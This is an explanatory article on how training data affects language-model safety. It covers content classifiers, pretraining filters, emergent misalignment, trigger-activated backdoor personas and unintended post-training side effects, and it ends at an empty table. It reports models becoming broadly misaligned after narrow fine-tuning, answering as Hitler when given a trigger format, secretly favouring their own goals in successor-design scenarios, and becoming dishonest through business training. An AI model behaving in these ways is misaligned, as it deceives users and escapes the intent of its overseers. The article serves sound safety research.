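# Judging training data by its effect on the model rather than by its content

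## Two meanings of a harmful training example

Much of the work of making a language model's training data safe is finding and removing harmful examples. An example can be harmful to read, because it is abusive, dangerous or illegal, or harmful to train on, because the model behaves worse afterwards. Often an example is both, but some are only one.

Some examples in Alpaca, a widely used public dataset of everyday instructions and answers, look harmless but can make a model less safe. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, trained a chat model on 100 of them, all ordinary questions answered with a list. The model fully answered none of the harmful requests in their test before this training and 71% afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that offensive text can help make a model less toxic. They trained small models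 from scratch on clean web text, adding posts to some of them from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for often abusive talk. After a standard round of further training, the model with a tenth of its text from 4chan wrote less toxic prose than the model with none.

### How a model learns from an example

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of general text, so it can continue almost any document. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one task. It can take little computing power with a common method called LoRA (low-rank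 adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains only small added matrices. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that methods of this kind typically train less than 1% of the parameters and still bring large gains.

A fine-tuning example is a prompt with a response. The loss on that example, which training lowers, measures how improbable the response is under the model. It is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the response, given everything before that token. A response the model would have written anyway therefore has a lower loss than a surprising one.

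To lower the loss, the training program computes the gradient, which records for every parameter how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. It then takes a small step downhill:

> new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The gradient thus gives the direction and size of the parameter change for a training example. It depends on the model's current parameters as well as the text, so the same example changes two models differently. Because a model uses the same parameters for everything it writes, a step that makes a list of packing tips more probable also very slightly changes the probability of every other response, including refusals.

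A representation is the vector of internal activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, that a model produces when it processes a text. He and colleagues, for example, use the final layer's activations at the last token of the response. Texts that a model handles in similar ways tend to have representations that point in similar directions, so representations are useful for comparing examples by something other than wording.

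### The two definitions

Harmful content is text in a training example that a reader would judge dangerous, abusive or illegal on its face. The judgement depends only on the text and the reader's standard, so it stays the same whichever model someone later trains on the text. Standards differ, and two careful readers may disagree about a murder scene in a novel.

Harmful effect is a worsening of a model's behaviour caused by training on the data, whatever the data says. Pinning it down takes more ingredients. Let D be the data in question, M the learner (the particular model in its present state), R the training recipe, C the rest of the training mix, and B some unwanted behaviour, such as answering requests for help with a burglary. Then:

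> effect of D on B = rate of B after training M by R on C and D together − rate of B after training M by R on C alone

The effect is harmful when the difference is positive. When B lies outside the subject or task of the data, the change is a side effect.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) use the simplest version, in which C is empty. They hold the recipe fixed, fine-tune a model on D, sample its answers to a set of prompts, and have a second model score how clearly each answer shows B. They count the average score as an effect only if it is above the 95% confidence interval for the same model before fine-tuning.

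The fuller subtraction, with a large C, can show how much the two definitions differ. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) removed the fifth of Tulu 3, a post-training dataset of 939,343 examples, that a judge model had rated least safe to read. They trained a small Qwen model on the rest and attacked it with an automated jailbreak, which searches for a string of characters that will stop the model from refusing. The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, was 47.3%, compared with 47.7% for the full dataset. Removing a different fifth, chosen by gradient, lowered it to 37%. This shows that a ranking by content can be nearly useless as a ranking by effect. It is only weak evidence about the value of removing truly vicious text, because the judge had to pick a fifth of a dataset that may have held little overtly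 bad material, and its rubric included problems as minor as financial advice without a disclaimer.

### What an effect depends on

M, R, C and B are all in the formula because changing any one of them can change the answer.

How much harm a dataset does depends partly on the model trained on it. *DataShield* (2026) compares three chat models after the same fine-tuning on 10,000 random Alpaca rows. Before fine-tuning, the models answered between 9.5% and 12.75% of the requests in a benchmark of direct harmful questions. Afterwards, Llama 3 answered 23.75%, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 both answered 61.75%. Testing the data on Llama 3 alone would have badly underestimated the risk to its successor, Llama 3.1. The gap between models also depends on the dataset. After fine-tuning on Dolly, another public instruction set, the two Llama models finished almost level, at 79% and 80.5%.

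A dataset that changes one model's behaviour often changes other models' behaviour in the same way. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that would change the behaviour of one small Qwen model, then fine-tuned five other models on the 6,575 that did. For 72% of these datasets, the behaviour increased significantly in all five models. They conclude that these side effects are largely properties of the data. That seems right about whether an effect appears, but their test doesn't establish how large it is in each model, and the size differs greatly in the Alpaca comparison.

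The recipe covers how the training runs, including the learning rate, the number of examples per step (the batch size), the number of passes through the data (epochs), and the order of the data. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) cut unsafe responses after training on harmless data from 16% to about 5% by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully. Smaller batches also tend to do more damage, according to He and colleagues. The evidence on epochs conflicts. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Qi and colleagues saw slightly less harm after five epochs than after one, whereas Lyu and colleagues saw harm grow with each pass. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mostly saw safety dip in the first two epochs and then recover, for reasons they say are still unclear. Decisions made long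 before fine-tuning also matter. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), models generally stayed safer through a later round of harmless mathematics training if the safety-oriented text had been introduced early in pretraining.

Other data in the training mix can mask a harmful example's effect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on blends of ordinary helpful chat and insecure code, which by itself makes these models misbehave on unrelated subjects. Even when the code made up 90% of the blend, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 25% and 43.3%.

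That last step changed only the test. A measured effect of zero therefore applies only to the prompts and judge used. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on school mathematics and found it safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. After they trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, it replied to harmful requests with single letters, and they found that the judge had wrongly marked many of those letters unsafe. Damage can also vary by subject. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), an early report that harmless data can weaken refusals, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety was consistently weaker after fine-tuning on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other categories.

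### One example and many

The formula gives a single row no fixed value, because the row's effect depends on the rest of the mix. Adding a row to a mix that already holds fifty near-copies of it does almost nothing, but adding it to a mix without them may matter. A row's value can sensibly be defined as the average difference it makes across many mixes drawn from the pool of available data. Results also vary between runs, because training involves random choices. When He and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 random Alpaca rows, the attack success rate was 13%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points over five runs. Ye and colleagues found that some of their datasets lost their side effect when they repeated the training.

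Training a large model thousands of times for each row is infeasible, so practical methods estimate the average or replace it with something that takes less compute. One such approach that He and colleagues point to is datamodels, which treat a model's performance as a function of the subset of data it trained on.

Adding up the effects of single rows also does not give the effect of the whole. In the 4chan experiments, Li and colleagues raised the share of 4chan text in steps of five percentage points while keeping the amount of clean text constant. They scored toxicity from 0 to 100 after preference tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to favour one of two answers. Going from no 4chan text to 5% lowered the score by about 5 points, and going from 5% to 10% lowered it by another 6.5. The step to 15% lowered it by only about half a point, and the step to 20% raised it by 2.5.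 The same kind of text reduced toxicity at first and then began to increase it. With only two pretraining runs at each share, the last two changes may be partly noise, but the early gains clearly do not continue.

The Alpaca results look like another case. Training on the 100 selected rows raised the attack success rate to 71%, while training on the full dataset they came from raised it only to 34.6%. Some of that gap may come from the training settings, since training ran for five epochs in small batches on the selected rows and one epoch in large batches on the full dataset.

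### Four combinations

A training example can be harmful in its content, its effect, both or neither, which gives four groups. Each entry below is grouped according to results from a particular learner, training recipe and test, and might fall into a different group with others.

| | Harmful effect | No harmful effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful content** | 100 explicit answers to harmful requests. Attack success rate of Llama 2 rises from 0 to 65.8% (He and colleagues) | 4chan posts as 10% of pretraining text. Toxicity after preference tuning is 27.5, against 38.9 without them (Li and colleagues) |
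| **No harmful content** | 100 Alpaca questions with lists for answers. Attack success rate of the same Llama 2 rises from 0 to 71% (He and colleagues) | The 1,000 Alpaca rows with the lowest risk scores. Attack success rate of Llama 3 falls from 12.75% to 1.5% (*DataShield*) |

The 4chan entry is the least stable. Straight after pretraining, the model with 4chan text was more toxic than the one without it, at 49.5 against 41.4, so a developer who stopped there would have to move the entry one column to the left. Li and colleagues explain the later reversal by proposing that a model with more toxic text to learn from represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so later training can suppress it with fewer side effects. This explanation fits their measurements on a one-billion-parameter model, but it may not extend to dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level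 data filtering* (2026) found that removing medical material token by token made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions.

An example's content is still evidence of its effect. The top left cell has many real cases, and in image generation *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that unsafe output rises with the share of unsafe pictures in the training data. But when the same study then fine-tuned its models on a collection that four separate judges had labelled entirely safe, unsafe output rose in every model.

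Someone responsible for a dataset has to consider both its content and its effect on the model, because different obligations attach to each. Privacy, legality and offence are matters of content. A file of medical records is a problem for whoever holds it even if no model ever repeats a line, and a post that does a model no harm can still be unlawful to distribute or distressing for an employee to read. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of screening, in which the developers removed personal data and sexual material from the pretraining text. What the finished model does to its users is a matter of effect, which can be harmful even when the content is unobjectionable. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills, used in training Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out after release to have made the model more dishonest.

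To decide whether a dataset is safe to train on, a developer can first screen its text and review the known ways that innocent-looking data changes a model's behaviour. The developer can then take measurements using the model to be trained, predict the effect of the dataset as a whole, and run trial training. Data from an outside supplier also needs an audit. The remaining questions are how much of this work current rules require and how far the evidence supports it.

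## Screening by content: what a classifier catches and what it misses

Developers usually start by screening a dataset's text, because this takes little compute and they can do it before choosing a model or training recipe. They use content classifiers, which label each example from its text alone. A content classifier can be a keyword list, a trained model or a general language model with written instructions. Better classifiers would avoid many of the errors current ones make, but even a perfect one would miss some harmful effects on the model.

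### How the tools work

The simplest filters check a page's web address or words against a list. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, excludes pages from blacklisted websites. A word list excludes pages that contain banned terms. Both methods take very little computation, but a word list cannot distinguish a slur aimed at someone from one discussed in an essay on racism.

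Trained moderation models take the surrounding text into account. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to label content safe or unsafe, and the probability it gives to the word "unsafe" can serve as a score. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, detects malicious requests, harmful responses and refusals (*ExpGuard*, 2026). Such models learn a fixed list of harms. Google's ShieldGemma covers four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment (*GuardReasoner-Omni*, 2026). *RealGuard* (2026) timed a classifier with 1 billion parameters at 29 milliseconds per input and one with 8 billion at 68. At the slower speed, checking every example in Tulu 3 one at a time would take about 18 hours.

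A developer can instead give a language model a written policy and have it judge each text against that policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model built for this. It is based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, which is quicker than retraining a classifier, but the model needs time and computing power to reason through each case. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate.

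To save money, developers often arrange filters in a cascade, where a cheap filter passes only the doubtful texts to a more expensive one. People can be the last stage. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, ran Llama Guard 3 over more than 40,000 rows. It flagged fewer than 200, few enough for people to read and discard the false alarms.

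### Finding explicit harm

Explicitly harmful answers are fairly easy to find when they resemble the examples in a tool's training data. Pan and colleagues hid 65 such answers among more than 41,000 ordinary conversations and had several tools rank every row. The 100 rows that WildGuard ranked as most suspicious included 89% of the harmful ones. In a second test with 97 harmful rows from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, that share fell to 47%. OpenAI's moderation tool found 29% in the first test and 16.5% in the second.

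*Safety-Flag* (2026) compares several moderation models on the same test items. Aegis, in the table below, is a variant of Llama Guard.

| Tool | Safe items wrongly flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose language models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

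Part of the difference comes from how readily each tool flags a text, since a stricter setting reduces misses but increases false alarms. However, WildGuard outperforms Aegis and the general-purpose models on both measures, so some tools are also better overall.

When screening training data, a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. In He and colleagues' experiments, 100 explicit harmful answers were enough to undo most of Llama 2's refusals. At the miss rate in the table, Llama Guard 3 would miss about 100 of 300 such answers. That estimate is probably too high for explicit material, because test sets tend to include hard cases.

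Performance also varies by subject. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested tools on harmful request-and-response pairs in eleven categories. OpenAI's tool detected 38% in its worst category and 95% in its best, and Llama Guard 4 ranged from 42% to 87%. Qwen3Guard, a model from Alibaba, detected at least 85% in every category on its strict setting. Its smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed at about 80% or above, so good detection doesn't require a large model.

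### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Filtering can also stop a model from learning a subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with different filters on the data, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology.

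Their cascade had two stages. For the first, they used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics, and ended up with a list of 6,178. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data without further checks. The remaining documents, roughly 8%, went to a small classifier fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, which rejected a document if any part of it scored above a threshold. The whole cascade used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

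They also tried the word list alone, deleting every document it flagged. On a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would give. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, excluding those that models could guess from the options, it fell from 43% to 35%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, dropped slightly, from 44.9% to 43.2%. Using the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final phase of training brought that score back to 44.8%.

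The effect of filtering was also fairly durable. Someone with a copy of the model can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on the removed material, and the filtered models resisted this for over ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection when a model can search for the missing information.

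Later work has made filtering more effective. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared removing whole documents about medicine with removing only the medical tokens. In a 1.8-billion-parameter model, document filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute about 30-fold, and token filtering reduced it as much as cutting compute more than 7,000-fold. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also interleaved ordinary training with steps that made medical text less probable. Restoring the missing ability in a 1-billion-parameter model took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

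How long the protection lasts depends heavily on what data an attacker can get. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The largest model became worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations, with almost no loss on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored its performance for at most about $80 of computing time. They estimate that a full fine-tuning attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost around $50. O'Brien and colleagues answer this kind of worry by arguing that the data is harder to obtain than the computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That argument is reasonable for knowledge that takes experts to assemble, but weak for protein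 sequences that are already in public databases.

A model may also learn some of the removed information from the data that remains. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that Evo 2's internal representations could be used to predict how dangerous a virus is, about as well as those of a model trained without the filter.

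### Removing too much

Filters that catch most documents on a subject tend to catch documents on related subjects too. The *Deep Ignorance* word list flagged 98% of the unwanted documents in one test, but only 44% of what it flagged was unwanted. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which appear in many harmless biology documents. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) separates toxic text from topical text, which discusses a harm to teach or criticise. Topical text made up 10.6% of its FineWeb sample, and a filter that cannot make this distinction could remove much of it.

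Removing refusals from training data is especially harmful. A row in which a user asks for a bomb recipe and the assistant declines contains a dangerous request, but it teaches the model to decline. Pan and colleagues included over 100 such rows in each of their datasets because earlier research had found that they make models safer. In their first test, 41 of the 100 rows WildGuard ranked as most suspicious were not harmful, though the researchers do not report how many of these were refusals. Judging the request and the response separately, as WildGuard can, should avoid most such mistakes.

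Filtering can also make refusals harder to teach later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* trained its models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, while the models whose data had only tokens removed did not have this problem.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones. Many of the added documents show an AI considering something harmful and deciding against it, so a filter meant to remove stories about AI misbehaviour might well delete them.

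### When toxic text helps

The cases so far involve text that a careful reader would have kept. The 4chan experiments raise the possibility that text can be correctly labeled toxic and still be worth including. The size of the benefit depends on what developers do after pretraining. Li and colleagues found that when 4chan text made up a tenth of the training data, toxicity after fine-tuning on example answers was 37.6, compared with 39.3 when the data had no 4chan text. The gain was much larger with steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it writes. Under weak steering, the score was 16.3 with the 4chan text and 36.3 without it.

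The 4chan data helped against an automated jailbreak only when the researchers also used steering. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 4chan data and 46% against the one trained without it. With no steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time against both. The toxic data seems to make later steering work better, but does little by itself.

This appears to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where removing unwanted text worked well. To investigate, O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), whose developers had filtered the data for harmful content generally. The filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge, which comes from a small number of precise documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness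 or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can learn without specialised facts.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* offers a possible explanation for this. To refuse questions on a subject missing from its training data, a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. To avoid being toxic, it has to distinguish good and bad uses of familiar words, and it may need to have seen the bad uses to do that. The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies filtered both kinds of text from the same model's data, which would test it more directly.

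### Errors a better classifier would fix

One way to sort a classifier's errors is to imagine replacing it with a perfect judge who reads each row in full and always labels its content as a panel of experts would. The judge would avoid many of the errors above. It would recognise harmful requests written in the style of ToxicChat, keep the essay on racism, and distinguish a refusal from a bomb recipe.

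Better training labels would improve real classifiers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that when some of its classifier's training labels were deliberately corrupted, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove more text made up for some of the damage, but it also removed more useful material.

A developer can add a new harm to a classifier's written policy in an afternoon, but only after someone has discovered it. If nobody yet knows that a certain kind of text makes models dishonest, no policy will mention it, so updating the fixed list of harms only partly repairs it.

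### Errors no judge of single texts could fix

Even a perfect judge of individual rows would miss harm that lies in a pattern across rows. Pan and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 short biographies labelled with the person's occupation, then added 150 biased examples. After training on this data, Llama 3 recognised male physicians more reliably than female ones by 16 percentage points, up from 4 without the biased examples. A biography of a female nurse, correctly labelled "nurse", is accurate and inoffensive. The bias comes from how often such rows occur compared with others, which nobody can see from a single row.

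The judge would also fail when the same text has different effects in different settings. The 4chan experiments showed that adding more of the same posts can help when they make up a small share of the training data and do damage when they make up a larger one. A judge that reads only the post has to label it the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. This also complicates rules that cap the proportion of harmful content, as Chinese standards do. Differences between models cause the same problem, though less so for side effects that appear in many models.

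Some rows contain nothing a content judge would object to. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard filters flag clearly harmful text, so they are not designed to find the ordinary Alpaca answers that weaken a model's refusals. Models can even acquire another model's preferences from lists of numbers. Context can matter too. Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave on other tasks, but may not do so if the user in the training example asked for the code for a security class. A judge could describe both versions correctly and still be unable to tell that only one would do damage.

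Rows with the same label can differ greatly in their effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), WildGuard labelled every row of a bad-advice dataset harmful, so its labels could not show which rows mattered most. *Bergson* (2026) fine-tuned a model mostly on biosecurity text and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's test performance. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens damaged that performance about 21 times as much as removing a random 10%.

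Pan and colleagues found a similar gap between detection and effect. Llama Guard 3 and their own gradient-based method each ranked 57 of the harmful rows in their top 100. Llama 3 retrained without Llama Guard's top 100 still answered half of the harmful test requests, the same as with no filtering. When it was retrained without the gradient-based method's top 100, it answered 5%. The test had only 20 requests, so these percentages are imprecise, but a difference of nine answers is hard to attribute to the small test alone.

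## Ordinary and narrow datasets that change behaviour elsewhere

Ordinary fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. One explanation is that such data trains the model to comply with requests in general. Researchers have since found stranger cases, in which data about one subject changes a model's behaviour on many others.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, answered with code that contained security flaws. The user had not asked for the flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. The trained model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. Dubiński and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original study, report that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

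When training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, researchers call it emergent misalignment. The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

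Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. In the first, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the second, usually called the educational dataset, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

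The educational dataset is the clearest evidence that similar content can have different effects. Both versions contain the same code, so a scanner that checks answers for vulnerabilities would flag the same rows in each. Only the requests differ, yet most of the harmful effect disappears in the educational version. The loss on a response depends on the prompt before it, so identical code can produce different changes to the model's parameters. Betley and colleagues suggested that secretly adding flaws to a user's program implies bad intent, while writing flawed code on request does not.

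Later tests show that the educational version is not entirely safe. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they surrounded those questions with text resembling the training prompts, including a note that the request was for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without this added text, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%.

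Nadaf could not reproduce the protective effect in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with between 4.5% and 8% after training on the educational version. In the first step of training, the insecure data did, as expected, push the model further towards misaligned answers than the educational version on 69% of 75 groups of test prompts. But that difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets had in common. A stated purpose clearly matters in OpenAI's models but may matter much less in smaller ones.

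The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

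Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, and subtle errors are harder for content screening to find. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since models trained on cartoonishly bad advice gave more absurd answers, which the judge counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect does not depend on breaking earlier safety training.

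More realistic data gave weaker results. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only when the trained model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks became more deceptive, but not broadly hostile. The strongest results come from synthetic datasets in which every answer is bad in the same way, and few developers would assemble such a dataset by accident.

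Some of the findings may also depend on details of the data that have little to do with its meaning. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported a similarly quick recovery in its own models, but found that differences in answer length largely explained it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on thirteen datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They note that the usual tests can also score a loss of ability as misalignment. A single overall rate is therefore a poor basis for calling one dataset more dangerous than another.

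### Old bird names and other harmless facts

An expert would find much less to object to in the datasets from "Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors", a later paper by Betley and colleagues, than in insecure code or bad medical advice. In one of them, a user asks for the name of a bird and the assistant gives one of 208 names that appear in Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) but have since gone out of use. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 adopted the persona of someone living in the nineteenth century. Ye and colleagues, who used the same persona as a target in their search for side effects, describe such a model as giving a date in the 1800s when asked and treating telegraphs and horse-drawn carriages as current.

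The original experiment found a much weaker effect in open models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) made it much stronger by adding more harmless data. They put the name Michael before every request answered with an old bird name, and James or Alice before requests answered with names from the same book that are still in use. A small Qwen model trained on only 600 old-name examples showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. Adding 20,000 current-name examples raised the rate to 71.9%, while it stayed low for users with other names. When the 5,000 examples in a training set were all old-name or all current-name, the persona appeared in at most 4.9% of answers.

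Clarke and colleagues propose that when every bird question gets an old-fashioned answer, the model can associate the style with birds, so it does not appear elsewhere. Once other bird questions get modern answers, they suggest, the name Michael is the best remaining clue to which style to use, and the model carries that association into other subjects. Someone who tested only the 600 rows would have wrongly concluded that they were almost harmless in any mix.

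Training on individually harmless facts can also give a model a harmful persona. Another dataset from the "Weird Generalization" paper has 90 personal questions whose answers match the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. A reviewer reading one row at a time would see only harmless facts like this. All 90 questions ask for the answer in an unusual format, and they are mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 trained on this mix behaves normally until a prompt asks for that format. Dubiński and colleagues found that it then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of their standard questions. Researchers use the term "backdoor" for hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue.

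### Accidental patterns in ordinary post-training data

Researchers built all of these datasets to produce a side effect. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the side effects of data that developers had assembled for ordinary use. Post-training data comes in chunks, each meant to teach a particular skill, and a model can learn accidental features of a chunk along with the skill. The study concentrated on Tulu 3, whose developers have released all of its training data.

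One batch of about 11,000 training examples teaches Tulu 3 to disagree with users who are mistaken. Around 250 of them correct false claims about inventions, for example in response to a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. Tulu 3 also learned to reject true claims in the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To check the cause, Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these examples. Removing them reduced the mistaken rejections, and so did adding questions about real inventors with answers that accepted the premise. Every version still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

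Each of those 250 answers is true and useful. The fault lies in the missing counterexamples.

For several other habits, Murray and colleagues found a likely source in the data but did not retrain the model to confirm it. Tulu 3 sometimes responds to formal language with unrequested code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. The model also sometimes names the research institute Ai2 as the creator of other companies' models. Its data includes just 220 examples that teach it that Ai2 created Tulu 3.

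Habits like these can make a model look less able than it is. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a batch that asks for very short answers. Tulu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, a control trained on different data, hardly changed.

Commercial models make similar mistakes. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. An automated search for prompts that elicit unjustified contradictions succeeded with 52% of its final prompts for Haiku 4.5 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures do not measure how often ordinary users see such mistakes, because the search keeps the prompts that work best. The developers' training data is also private, so Murray and colleagues can only infer that it causes the mistakes.

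### Documents about AI

Pretraining data can have side effects too. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how its training text describes AI systems. The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first version used unfiltered text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, which meant discarding about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. These documents, which included news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots, showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

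The test asked the model to choose between two actions in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor could give the successor the goals their developers had specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which they used to check whether the models had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. The table shows the share of misaligned choices.

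| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the good examples carried over to the held-out questions, but the harm from the bad ones did not. All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, much as 4chan posts made a model easier to detoxify in Li and colleagues' experiments.

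Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, and the technique lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points. This makes it practical for a developer that already has a pretrained model. The main doubt is about the measurement, because a model that picks the better of two written options may not act the same way when it carries out a long task with real tools.

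### Business training at Anthropic

Claude Opus 4.7, a released model, was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 4.8, reports that Anthropic discovered this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8.

Vending-Bench 2 is a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Andon Labs, which created the simulation, found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the worrying conduct it had seen in other recent models. But Opus 4.8 was also worse at business, falling for scams more easily and negotiating less favourable deals.

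| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 final balance | Opus 4.8 final balance |
|---|---|---|
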